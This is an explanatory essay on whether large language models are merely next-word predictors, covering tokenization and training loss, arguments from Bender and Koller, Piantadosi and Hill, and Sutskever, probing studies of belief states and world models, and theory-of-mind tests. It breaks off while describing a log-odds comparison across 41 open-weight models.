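# Why large language models are not simply next-word predictors, and where the description still holds

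## What it means to call a language model a next-word predictor

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces text in reply. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the network learns to predict how passages of existing writing continue. This is why people call the models "next-word predictors", often with a "just" in front. Some people use the phrase only to describe how the technology works. Others conclude that a system that only predicts words cannot reason, and cannot carry information about anything except words. Whether that follows depends on what a speaker means by the phrase, and the possible meanings are easier to tell apart once the reader knows how the models work.

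### How a model reads and writes

Before a model processes a text, a separate program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which one common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and converts to the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. A token need not mean anything by itself. Developers derive the full set of tokens, the vocabulary, from a body of text before training starts and then leave it fixed (*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, 2026). A vocabulary can have about 100,000 entries (*Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*, 2026).

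The model outputs a probability for each of those entries. The network first computes a score for each token. A function called softmax then raises the number e to the power of each score and divides each result by the total, so that the probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. With a toy vocabulary of three tokens and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. After "The capital of Germany is", a good model assigns most of the probability to "Berlin" and the rest to "a", "currently", "Bonn" and, in tiny amounts, every other token. Next-token prediction means only assigning a probability to every possible next token, given all the tokens before it.

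To generate text, a program picks one token from the list, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. It can pick the most probable token each time or draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. Random draws are one reason the same question can get different answers. The loop repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end. A 500-token reply takes about 500 runs of the model. Generating one token at a time is more a convention than a necessity. *Multi-Token Prediction via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a way to train a model to predict several tokens at once.

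This loop does not imply that the system can only "think" one word ahead. The probability of a whole text equals the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on to the end. This holds for any source of text, including one that plans. If a poet settles on a rhyme before starting the line, an observer could in principle work out the poet's next-word probabilities, and they would reflect the plan. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) points out that this is only one of several possible ways to break up the probability of a text.

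### What pretraining rewards

During pretraining the network receives a stretch of real text and outputs its probabilities for the next token, and the training program compares them with the token that actually comes next. The penalty, or loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token:

loss = −ln p(actual next token)

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses the example sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog". After "The quick brown fox", the actual next token is "jumps". If the model gave "jumps" a probability of 0.25, the loss is −ln 0.25, or 1.39 nats (the unit used with the natural logarithm). The loss would be 0.11 nats at a probability of 0.9 and 4.61 nats at 0.01. It depends only on the probability of the actual token, so giving "leaps" a probability of 0.7 would not reduce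 it. An optimization algorithm then slightly adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make "jumps" more probable. The same happens with "over" as the target after "The quick brown fox jumps", and at every other position in a corpus that can hold trillions of words.

Since logarithms turn products into sums, the losses at all positions in a document add up to the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the whole document. An average loss of 1.39 nats per token corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among four equally likely tokens. The model always predicts from the real preceding text during training, but in use it predicts from its own earlier choices, including any mistakes.

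The formula does not specify how the model arrives at its probabilities. In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, set up the same prediction task with a look-up table in place of a network. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the table as a list of how often each symbol follows each short run of preceding symbols in the training data. The loss given above can also score such a table. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a table that covers every possible run of five preceding tokens needs 10^25 rows, and no corpus could fill more than a tiny fraction of them. A network that predicts well after a thousand tokens of text that nobody has written before must therefore do something other than look up counts in such a table.

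According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), most major models still share this objective and the same network design, the transformer. Pretraining yields only a base model, which continues text well but follows instructions unreliably. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of good answers, using the same next-token loss on a much smaller, better dataset. They then commonly apply reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they receive a higher reward, for instance because human raters preferred them. Many recent models also undergo training that leads them to write out long intermediate work before they answer.

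### Three claims in one phrase

Calling a language model a next-word predictor can be a claim about its training, in which developers optimized it to predict the next token. It can also be a claim about its output, which the system produces by repeatedly choosing a token based on next-token probabilities. When the claim is about the computation that produces those probabilities, it usually means that the network holds only statistics about which words tend to follow which.

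The training claim is true of every base model but incomplete for nearly every product that people use. The output claim is true of standard chat models, except for designs that emit several tokens together. Even where both claims are true, the claim about computation remains open. Suppose a text reads "48 + 37 =" and the next token is "85". A network that had memorized this sum would give "85" a high probability, and so would a network that had learned a procedure for adding and carrying. Both networks have the same training objective and emit the answer in the same way, so those facts alone cannot show which network is which.

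In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) use the term "redescription fallacy" for the argument that because models learn by reducing their next-token error, predicting tokens is all they do, and so they cannot reason. They object that this argument ignores post-training and treats the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does. The second mistake is more serious because it would still be a mistake if models had no post-training.

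Millière and Buckner do not claim that exposing a bad argument refutes its conclusion, but they do reject the crudest version of the claim about computation. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that converses by searching a giant database of every possible exchange. Language models do not work this way, since they can memorize only a limited amount and they produce text that is absent from their training data. A more careful sceptic holds that the models fill in between memorized examples, do well on cases similar to those examples, and fail beyond them. Some evidence supports this view, notably cases where a superficial change to a question makes performance collapse. Experiments on trained models are needed to decide between this view and its rivals.

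In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, the philosophers Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) object to the word "just". They point out that nobody says language models are just number crunchers, even though arithmetic is all the hardware performs. They explain that optimization gave the arithmetic a function, predicting tokens, and argue that later optimization can add other functions. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its maker reworked it for play. Many people use WD-40 as a lubricant, but in their view it remains a water displacer because its maker never reworked it for lubrication. Post-training gives language models new functions in the way that reworking gave Play-Doh one. This seems right, but it concerns only what a system is for. The argument doesn't apply to a base model, which has had no post-training, and it doesn't address what any model computes.

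Their other argument gets closer. Picture one system that answers questions about baseball and another that gives baking advice. Both predict next tokens. The fact that they do so cannot explain why the first can name pitchers from the 1970s and is hopeless on how to whisk an egg. An explanation has to mention what each network has learned about its subject. (Grzankowski and colleagues also keep their target separate from the "stochastic parrot" charge, which concerns whether models have any grip on meaning.)

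The vision scientist David Marr held that a full account of an information-processing system must say what problem the system solves, by what procedure, and on what physical substrate. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) applies his scheme to these models. "It predicts the next token" states the problem, while the disagreement over that description is really about whether the procedure is shallow or rich. Scott Alexander also distinguishes levels in a later essay, *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (February 2026). He reports the common objection that all the later training merely adds layers to a machine that still runs on next-token prediction, and answers that it rests on "a confusion of levels". He argues that at whatever level an AI system is a next-token predictor, a human being is a predictor of the next piece of sense data. That comparison is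 disputable and proves nothing about what a given model contains, but the point about levels does not depend on it.

### Bowman's case in 2023

An influential early attempt to put evidence behind the distinction came from Samuel Bowman, a researcher at New York University and the AI company Anthropic. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, surveyed points that he thought public debate was missing. One of them was that language models often appear to learn and use representations of the outside world. An internal representation, in this sense, is a pattern in a model's internal activity that carries information about something and plays a part in producing the output. He listed seven kinds of result:

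- Internal representations of colour words closely mirror facts about human colour perception.
- Models can infer what the author of a document knows or believes, and use the inference to predict how the document continues.
- Models internally represent the properties and locations of objects in a story, and these representations change as the story reveals more.
- Models can, at least sometimes, give instructions for drawing novel objects.
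- Models that learned a board game from lists of moves alone represent the state of the board at each turn.
- Models can tell common misconceptions from true facts, and often have well-calibrated internal estimates of how likely a claim is to be true.
- Models pass many tests of commonsense reasoning, including the Winograd Schema Challenge, whose design is meant to exclude purely textual clues.

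The results on colour words, stories and board games come from looking inside models, while those on drawing and commonsense tests come from what models write. The result on misconceptions draws on both. Bowman did not separate these kinds of evidence, but the difference is important.

He concluded that models of the time seemed to form such representations "only weakly and sporadically", but he expected the effect to grow more robust with scale because the evidence was clearest in the largest and most recent models. He thought it was misleading to argue from the premise that language models are nothing but statistical next-word predictors to the conclusion that they cannot learn or reason about anything but text, though he accepted that the premise was "technically correct in some cases". For a growing number of systems, he thought even the premise was "literally false", since developers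 were adding interactive training on human judgements, image processing and software tools. That last point is an objection to the claim about training. The list of seven bears on the claim about computation, and it would matter even for a model trained only on text.

The survey is now a historical starting point, since the newest model in it is GPT-4, from March 2023. Bowman was gathering results to support a thesis, so his list does not show how often researchers looked for representations and found none. His caption describes the best-known drawing demonstration, a unicorn, as "potentially cherry-picked". He also wrote that no technique yet existed for satisfactorily laying out what knowledge or reasoning a model used to produce an output.

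### Probes, interventions and world models

To find out what a model computes, researchers must translate billions of numbers into a statement such as "the network represents whether the subject is singular or plural". Millière and Buckner use this example to explain the standard method. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a competent model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. A researcher suspects that some layer of the network represents the subject's grammatical number.

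The first tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a given piece of information in the model's internal activity. For example, a researcher might record the activity at one layer for many sentences whose subject is known to be singular or plural, train the probe to tell the two apart on some of the sentences, and test it on the rest. High accuracy shows that the information is present but not that the model uses it, since a network may carry information that has no effect on its output.

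Researchers can address that gap with a causal intervention, in which they change the model's internal activity and check whether the output changes as predicted. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 experiment by Lasri and colleagues, who erased information about grammatical number from a model's activity and found that this directly impaired its subject–verb agreement. Interventions can also help explain errors. If the model wrongly picks a plural verb for a singular subject, and the probe reads "plural", the researcher can push the activity towards "singular" and see whether the model then picks the correct verb. If it does, that is decent evidence that the model had misrepresented the subject. A correlation between activity and output would not be enough to support that diagnosis.

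Here, a "world model" means an internal representation of the state of some world, and of how that state changes, that the language model's predictions depend on. The "world" can be as small as a game board. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) use the example of a disease outbreak, where a world model would preserve the spatial and causal relations among the people in the population. A network that only had a separate pattern for each person would not have a world model, because it would not represent those relations.

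Some disagreements about whether a system "has a world model" depend on how strictly the term is defined. Some writers apply it to any system that predicts impressively well. Others require that the representation be globally coherent, with no contradictions between its parts, or that the system can use it to simulate and compare possible futures before acting. A model could pass the minimal test, with positive results from both probes and interventions, and fail either of the stricter ones.

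### What test scores can and cannot settle

Most evidence about language models consists of test scores, and it is not obvious what these show about whether a model understands something. Chen, Grimm, Russakovsky and Lombrozo draw a useful distinction between two accounts of understanding. On an ability-based account, understanding something means performing well on tasks that involve it, such as answering questions, making predictions and handling new cases. On a model-based account, understanding means having the right internal representations or procedures, and performance is evidence of them.

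They imagine two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a finite table of real measurements. EQUATION computes the distance as half of g times the square of the time, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, ignoring air resistance. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION gets 76%. One scientist, Dr Benchmark, concludes that LOOK-UP has the deeper understanding. Another, Dr Decode, prefers EQUATION because its formula captures how distance depends on time, which is at best implicit in the table. The two scientists agree on every fact about the systems, so a longer test of the same kind would not settle their disagreement.

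A different kind of test might distinguish LOOK-UP from EQUATION. When given a time that is missing from the table, LOOK-UP fails while EQUATION still gives an answer. So someone who holds an ability-based account can also prefer EQUATION, provided that the test includes cases that aren't stored. For the model-based account, even that result is indirect evidence, because it makes a table less likely as an explanation without showing what is there instead.

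Studies of a model's internals have the opposite weakness, because finding a representation with a probe does not establish that the model can use it. Most people would not say that someone understood gravity if that person's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation but they misapplied it every time. Chen and colleagues also warn that the methods for finding representations work under limited conditions and can be unreliable. They note that some people add further requirements to either account of understanding, such as the right causal history (contact with actual strawberries, at least through the people who wrote about them) or conscious experience. Test scores and probes will not persuade people who require conscious experience.

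The claim that a language model merely holds statistics about words concerns the model's internal workings, so it calls for evidence from inside the model. Test scores can still count for or against the claim, to the extent that the test rules out easier ways of getting the right answer. A model may have seen the test items or close copies in its training data, a problem called contamination. It may also use a heuristic, a rule that works in common cases without tracking what makes the answer right, such as matching the verb to the nearest noun. Low scores can mislead too, because a model may have the capacity a task is meant to measure but fail on some incidental demand of the task.

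## Arguments about what prediction alone can teach

Part of the dispute is about what a network could in principle learn from text. Sceptics argue that text leaves out the connection between words and the things people use them to talk about, so no amount of training to predict text can teach it. Their opponents argue that text contains traces of whatever produced it, and that a good enough predictor must learn them.

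### The octopus and the parrot

The best-known sceptical argument comes from two computational linguists. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, use "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file. They define meaning as the relation between a form and the communicative intent behind it. Someone who says "Open the window!" wants a listener to do something to an actual window, which is not a piece of language. To understand the sentence is to work back from the words to that intent. The argument then goes like this:

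- Meaning connects linguistic forms to something outside language.
- A language model's training data contain only forms.
- Forms alone carry too little information to recover the connection.
- Therefore a system trained only to predict forms cannot learn meaning, however much text it receives.

Bender and Koller illustrate this with two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics, and in time it can predict B's replies accurately. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions. The octopus does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which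 B often wrote in similar exchanges. A may accept this reply, but only because A reads meaning into it. Finally, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks, and the octopus fails to help.

In Bender and Koller's second example, developers train a model on all the Java code on GitHub, without ever showing it what any program does when it runs, and then ask it to execute a program. They agree that this test is absurdly unfair because the training data lack the necessary information, and they think ordinary text has the same gap.

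The first statement in the argument is a definition, and the second is true of a model trained purely on text, so the argument depends on the claim that forms carry too little information. The octopus example makes this claim look stronger than it is, because the octopus only hears two people chatting. A web-scale corpus also contains knot-tying manuals, mechanics textbooks and accounts of bear attacks. Bender and Koller considered this objection and answered that quantity is irrelevant because people keep forming new intentions, so the octopus "would need to memorize infinitely many stimulus-response pairs". But this assumes that a learner without meaning can only memorize replies. It might instead learn a procedure that also works for messages it has never seen, as the EQUATION system did for times that were missing from the table.

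The bear story also contains a prediction about behaviour. When Bender and Koller gave a similar plea to GPT-2, a model from 2019, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give usable advice in such cases. This does not refute the argument, because those chatbots have had post-training and many have also learned from images, and Bender and Koller explicitly accepted that pairing text with something else in training could teach some meaning. They protected the argument more completely when they wrote that accurate translation might, surprisingly, turn out not to require understanding if a system learned to do it from separate texts in two languages alone. If sceptics treat every success this way, no test score can count against them, but they also lose any basis for predicting what a text-trained model will be unable to do.

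The term "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), a paper mostly about the social risks of large models, such as bias in their training data. It describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to how they combine, without reference to meaning. It also explains why the output fools people. Readers automatically interpret any text by building a partial picture of its writer and guessing what that writer wants to convey. They do this even when nobody wrote the text, so the coherence they perceive comes from them.

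That explanation is plausible, but it shows only that a fluent reply is weak evidence of understanding. Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue separately that the output cannot rest on communicative intent, a model of the world or a model of the reader's mind, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. This argument is reasonable for communicative intent but much less convincing for a model of the world, which a system might acquire without ever addressing anyone. Researchers can also test the claim about a world model by looking inside networks. In El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026), an interview about the book she wrote with the sociologist Alex Hanna, Bender still says that language models manipulate only form.

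Grzankowski and colleagues point out that calling a language model a parrot doesn't imply that it is a next-word predictor, or vice versa. A next-word predictor could in principle use meanings, and real parrots mimic sounds without predicting words.

### Meaning as relations between concepts

The psychologist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill dispute the definition of meaning. In *Meaning without Reference in Large Language Models* (2022), they argue that the meaning of a concept comes largely from its conceptual role, which is how it relates to other concepts. For example, a person who knows how "uncle" relates to "parent", "brother" and "child" knows most of what the word means, even if they have never met an uncle. "Unicorn" has a meaning although it refers to nothing. Text contains a lot of information about such relations, so a model could learn this part of meaning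 from text alone.

In their view, one can tell whether a model has meanings only by examining how its internal states relate to each other, not from its architecture, training data or objective. This makes the question an empirical one, whereas Bender and Koller tried to settle it in advance. The argument does not show that any given model has the right internal relations.

Relations between words also leave something out. "Left" and "right" have almost mirror-image relations to other words. Text does distinguish them, for instance by reporting that most people are right-handed, but a reader with only such reports might still not know which hand is which. Bender and Koller make a related point about similarity between words, which they say reflects meaning only weakly and won't help anyone build a coconut catapult. The two camps could agree on everything the octopus knows and still disagree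 about whether to call it meaning. For understanding what a network computes, which relations it has learned matters more than whether we call them meaning.

### What good prediction requires

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has given the best-known argument that prediction can teach understanding. He imagines a detective novel with a complicated plot, many characters and scattered clues. On the last page the detective names the culprit, and a model can predict that name reliably only if it has worked out who did it. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, quote his general claim that predicting the next token well means that you "understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". They call this intuition natural but not formal.

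In a simple example, someone secretly picks one of two coins with equal odds and tosses that coin repeatedly. One coin is fair and the other lands heads 90% of the time. A predictor sees only the results so far and must give a probability for the next one. Before the first toss, the best forecast for heads is 0.70, halfway between 0.5 and 0.9.

Now suppose the first three tosses are heads. The fair coin does this with probability 0.5³ = 0.125 and the biased coin with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. Since the coins started with equal odds, the probability that the biased one is in use is

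0.729 / (0.729 + 0.125) ≈ 0.854

and the best forecast of another head is

0.854 × 0.9 + 0.146 × 0.5 ≈ 0.84.

A predictor that kept the probability of heads at 0.70 would have an expected loss of 0.49 nats on the fourth toss, against 0.44 for the best forecast. One that copied the observed frequency would put heads at 100% and have an infinite loss at the first tail. If the fourth toss is a tail, the best forecast for heads on the next toss drops to 0.72, because tails are much more likely with the fair coin.

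The predictor cannot reach the lowest loss without information about which coin is in use, even though its task does not include identifying the coin. The best forecast always equals 0.5 plus 0.4 times the probability that the coin is the biased one, so anyone who sees the forecast can calculate that probability.

The predictor in this example could make the right forecasts in at least two ways. It could store a forecast for every possible string of results, although it would need more than a million entries for strings of 20 tosses. It could also keep a single running score that rises by 0.59 with each head and falls by 1.61 with each tail, and convert the score into a forecast. (These numbers are the logarithms of how much each result favours one coin over the other.) As with the memorized and the calculated sum, the output alone doesn't show which method the predictor uses. The string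 of heads and tails doesn't show that there is a coin either, because a computer program with two settings could produce exactly the same statistics. The predictor must track a hidden fact with two possible values, and Bender and Koller could consistently accept this while denying that the predictor knows what a coin is.

Another problem with the detective novel argument is that it concerns the best possible prediction. Suppose the novel has 100,000 tokens and six suspects. Raising the culprit's probability on the last page from one in six to 0.9 reduces the loss at that token by 1.69 nats. Averaged over the book, this is less than 0.00002 nats per token. A model can therefore predict the novel very well, by the usual measure, without solving the crime. Training does reward solving it, but other improvements in prediction reduce the loss far more.

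Building on a classic theorem in cryptography, *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves that if a test can tell a model's continuations from real ones, the model's next-token loss can be lowered. Roughly, better next-token prediction would remove even flaws that a program could detect only over many tokens, such as a story that contradicts itself. The result does not show that actual training will find the improvement, or how a network that found it would work inside.

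### Belief states in trained networks

Shai and colleagues looked for the equivalent of the coin probabilities inside small trained transformers. Their data came from hidden Markov models, which are machines that move at random between hidden states and emit a token with each move. The network sees only the tokens. An ideal observer who knew how the machine worked would hold a probability for each hidden state, called a belief state, and would update it after every token x:

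η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

Here η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities. T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table that gives, for each pair of states, the probability of moving from the first to the second while emitting x. The bold **1** is a column of ones, so the denominator is the sum of the numerator's entries, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1. With the coins, a head multiplies the fair coin's probability by 0.5 and the biased coin's by 0.9 before this rescaling, as in the calculation above.

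In their first experiment, the machine had three hidden states and three tokens. A belief about three states can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state. For this machine, the beliefs an ideal observer passes through form an intricate fractal. The researchers used linear regression to map the network's 64 last-layer activations to the correct beliefs, and the resulting points formed the same fractal. The fractal also appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the inputs and applied it to the other 80%, and it emerged gradually during training. When they shuffled the beliefs so that each input had the wrong one, the regression placed every point in the middle of the triangle, which showed that it had not imposed the fractal on arbitrary data.

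Perhaps the network represents only its own next-token forecast, since in that process, as with the coins, the forecast closely mirrors the belief. Ruling this out requires a case where beliefs differ but forecasts agree. Shai and colleagues illustrate such a case with a machine that emits 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats. An observer who starts at an unknown point and sees "01" knows that the random digit is next. An observer who sees "10" cannot tell whether 0 or 1 is next. Both should forecast 50% for each digit. But if the next digit turns out to be 0, the digit after it must be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. A predictor that discarded this difference because it did not affect the next token would make a worse forecast one token later.

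For the test, the researchers used a machine that emits two random binary digits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 otherwise. The machine has 36 distinct belief states, and the network represented them differently even though many share the same next-token forecast. Distances between the correct beliefs accounted for 95% of the variation in distances between the network's representations, compared with 31% for distances between the forecasts. The researchers recovered the full pattern only from all the layers together.

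This is strong evidence that training on the next token can produce information about more than the next token, but it comes from probes. Shai and colleagues did not intervene on the beliefs they found or test whether the network updates them by anything like the formula. Their machines had three to five hidden states and at most three tokens. For natural language, an exact belief state would need more numbers than the network can hold, so a model would have to compress it, and nobody has established what it would keep. Their theory also describes optimal predictors, which real language models are not, though in their experiments networks with lower loss represented the beliefs more accurately.

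*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) studies the question in a simple spatial world. A walker starts at the centre of a grid and takes 20 steps left, right, up or down. In one version it must end where it started, and all routes that do so are equally likely. The network reads the moves so far and predicts the next. The best forecast depends only on the walker's position and the number of steps left, not on the order of the earlier moves. After four steps to the right, for example, the next step is left with probability 0.39, right with probability 0.14, and up or down with probability 0.23 each.

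The transformers reached the lowest possible loss, and the researchers could also see how they did it. The attention component, which combines information from earlier tokens, averaged the moves with roughly equal weight. Left and right had opposite codes, as did up and down, so the average gave the walker's position divided by the number of steps taken. Three numbers for position and time accounted for 86 to 99% of the variation in activity at this stage, and later processing turned these numbers into a prediction. Networks trained with different destinations or obstacles had very similar activity right after the attention stage, but their activity diverged in later stages. They seem to compute the walker's position first and then apply the rules of their particular version.

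In the version with obstacles, three positions allow only a step up or down, with equal probability. The network distinguished these positions even though the next step has the same probabilities in all three. The explanation from the 0-1-random machine may not fully account for this. A recurrent network can't look back at earlier tokens, so its running summary has to retain whatever will matter later. A transformer can reread the earlier moves at each step. The study attributes the surplus detail partly to the architecture, in which attention computes position with so little computation that there is little to gain from discarding it.

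The researchers also trained 60 recurrent networks on the same walks. The networks reached the same optimal loss, and probes could read position and time from their activity, but this information was mixed with other activity and had no separate stage of its own. So optimal prediction did not determine how the networks organized the information. Shai and colleagues mention an even clearer case, a transformer with weights chosen by hand. It predicts the two-digits-and-comparison process perfectly, yet a linear probe does not find the belief states in it. Researchers can use the argument from prediction to decide what information to look for, but they still have to check whether it can be found in a given network. Later experiments have done so in more complex settings, such as the board game Othello.

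### Confusing levels of explanation

Grzankowski and colleagues also draw on biology to argue that "just a next-token predictor" confuses levels of explanation. They compare the phrase with the gene's-eye view of evolution, on which genes are the only things natural selection acts on. They think both appeal to us for the same reason, which is that once we know how something is assembled, we seem to know everything about it. Biologists found that they needed more than the gene's-eye view because some stretches of DNA spread by copying themselves at the expense of the genome they sit in, and describing that conflict requires considering selection on the genome as well as on the gene. The philosopher David Hull therefore distinguished replicators, which get copied, from interactors, such as organisms, which deal with the environment and so affect which replicators survive. Grzankowski and colleagues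 see tokens as the units of assembly and sentences and paragraphs as the organized wholes.

Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that language models are next-token predictors and also devices that map networks of associations between tokens. A sceptic who calls the models parrots can accept this, since parrots in that sense can still learn associations between tokens. The analogy cannot show that those associations stand for anything beyond the tokens. Grzankowski and colleagues also claim a formal link between evolution and reinforcement learning. That fits some post-training, but in standard pretraining the model doesn't try out tokens and receive rewards for them.

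In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander notes that evolution selected human brains for survival and reproduction, but a person doing a maths problem is thinking about maths. He argues that next-token prediction likewise shaped the network but need not appear in its "thoughts". He cites an Anthropic study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model represents the number of characters so far as a position along a curve in six dimensions, and compares lengths by rotating such curves. Although this is a next-token task, the mechanism looks nothing like a list of which words tend to follow which. But the length of a line is a fact about text, so the example does not establish Alexander's broader, tentative suggestion that the inside of a model, described abstractly, "probably looks like a world-model".

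Keller and Eisenmann identify two mistakes in arguments against machine understanding. The first, which is close to the redescription fallacy, is to infer simple processing from a simple objective. Survival and reproduction are also simple objectives, yet they gave rise to intermediate goals as complicated as defending a territory and forming social bonds. The second is to treat a cognitive ability as all or nothing, so that any failure on a task proves the ability absent. They conclude only that it is premature to dismiss the possibility that language models understand, and their argument supports no more than that. Natural selection with the same objectives also produced bacteria, so a simple objective can lead to either simple or complicated machinery.

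## Theory-of-mind tests

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or know, and use this to predict their behaviour. Psychologists have long measured it in children with short stories about characters who hold mistaken beliefs. Researchers can give language models much the same tests because the stories are text. The results matter to the dispute over next-word prediction because the right answer depends on what a character has seen, which can differ from what is true and from what the text mentions most often.

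### A false-belief story and its control

The standard test is the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983 to find out when children understand that other people can be wrong. Keller and Eisenmann put the age at four to six. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, February 2026) gives a typical example. David and Marta buy wine for a party. David stores it in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. David comes home and wants to serve it, and the text ends with "David thinks the wine is in the". David did not see Marta move the wine, so the next word should be "garage".

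In the true-belief control, David is there when Marta moves the wine, and the next word should be "fridge". Without this control, the answer "garage" would prove little, because a system could produce it by always naming the place where David put the wine. That system would get every false-belief story right and every true-belief story wrong. A system that always named the wine's actual location would do the reverse. Over equal numbers of both versions, each would score 50%. To get both versions right, a system has to use some information about whether David was there.

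True-belief control stories also help to explain failures. *Towards Safety Evaluations of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) uses them as a baseline, because a model that fails even these may simply not have followed the plot.

The wine story is an "unexpected transfer" task. In the other common form, "unexpected contents", a character finds a closed container with a misleading label, and the reader must work out what the character thinks is inside.

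### The early dispute

The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave both kinds of task to 11 language models in a study he posted in February 2023 and published in 2024. A research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks, so that the models would not have seen the stories in training. In the published version, a model had to answer eight stories correctly to solve a task: a false-belief story, three true-belief controls, and reversed versions of all four. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children in earlier studies. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of training.

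The best-known reply, Ullman's *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), appeared within weeks of the first version of Kosinski's paper. Ullman made small changes to Kosinski's stories. In one story, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She cannot see inside, so she should expect chocolate. GPT-3.5 passed this version, but when Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn, it still answered as if she believed the label. Ullman argued that researchers should be sceptical of such abilities by default and give outlying failures more weight than a good average score.

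*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) recounts Kosinski's objection that Ullman had picked two of the 40 tasks and written eight true-belief scenarios that one GPT-3 model failed to solve. The objection is fair as a point about failure rates, which hand-picked failures cannot establish, but Ullman's argument does not depend on a rate. The transparent bag is in effect a true-belief control. If a model answers "chocolate" whether or not the character can see the popcorn, its original success is no evidence that it considered what she could see.

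*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B with human participants on a wider range of tests. According to the summary in *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT*, people and models both scored near the maximum on false-belief stories. GPT-4 recognized irony better than people did, while the other two models did worse. On faux pas stories, in which a speaker says something awkward because they don't know a relevant fact, the two GPT models struggled, while LLaMA2-70B did at least as well as people. Further analysis suggested that LLaMA2-70B was inclined to attribute ignorance to speakers. The speaker in a faux pas story really is ignorant, so this habit produces correct answers, just as always answering "garage" does in a false-belief test without a control.

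Contamination was another worry, since many of Strachan and colleagues' stories came from earlier publications and GPT-4 had probably seen them in training. *ToMBench* (2024) therefore used newly written test items. GPT-4 scored 75.3% overall, against 86.1% for people, but outscored people on the false-belief stories. The paper does not treat that result as evidence of a human-level theory of mind, and notes that the stories often follow one plot, in which one person moves something without another knowing. A model can still recognize a familiar plot even when new wording prevents it from reciting a memorized answer.

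Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, investigated why models fail on the transparent container. They changed the stories in small steps, each designed to test one explanation for the failure. Their results suggest that models often did poorly because they missed the commonsense inference that a person who sees a transparent container recognizes what is in it. Keller and Eisenmann report that many of the errors disappeared when the text spelled out such implications. They see this as a gap in the models' knowledge of the physical world rather than an inability to represent beliefs.

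This explanation only partly excuses the models' errors. It is a physical fact that glass and clear plastic let light through, but getting from "she can see it" to "she knows what it is" requires an inference about a mind, which could reasonably count as part of theory of mind. Spelling out the implication also makes the task easier, because a story that states what a character recognizes leaves less to infer. Still, Pi and colleagues' finding shows that a model that answers wrongly about Ullman's transparent bag may still be able to use information about what characters know once it has that information.

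### Next-word probabilities in 41 models

Most of these studies used a few closed models and scored only their written answers. Trott and colleagues instead examined 41 open-weight models, whose developers publish the networks, so researchers can see the probability a model gives every possible next word. They used these probabilities to test whether next-word prediction depends on what a character knows.

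They wrote no new stories but reused the passages from a 2023 study by some of the same researchers, who had created them from scratch. There are 12 scenarios, each in 16 versions, which makes 192 passages. The versions combine four two-way choices:

- The character is present or absent when the object moves.
- The last sentence refers to the belief explicitly ("David thinks the wine is in the") or implicitly ("David looks for the wine in the").
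- Either the original or the final location comes first in the story.
- Either location is the more recent one when the story ends.

Every passage mentions each location twice, so a model can't do well across the whole set by choosing the location mentioned first, last or most often.

For each passage, the researchers compared the probabilities of the two locations as the next word:

log-odds = ln p(original location) − ln p(final location)

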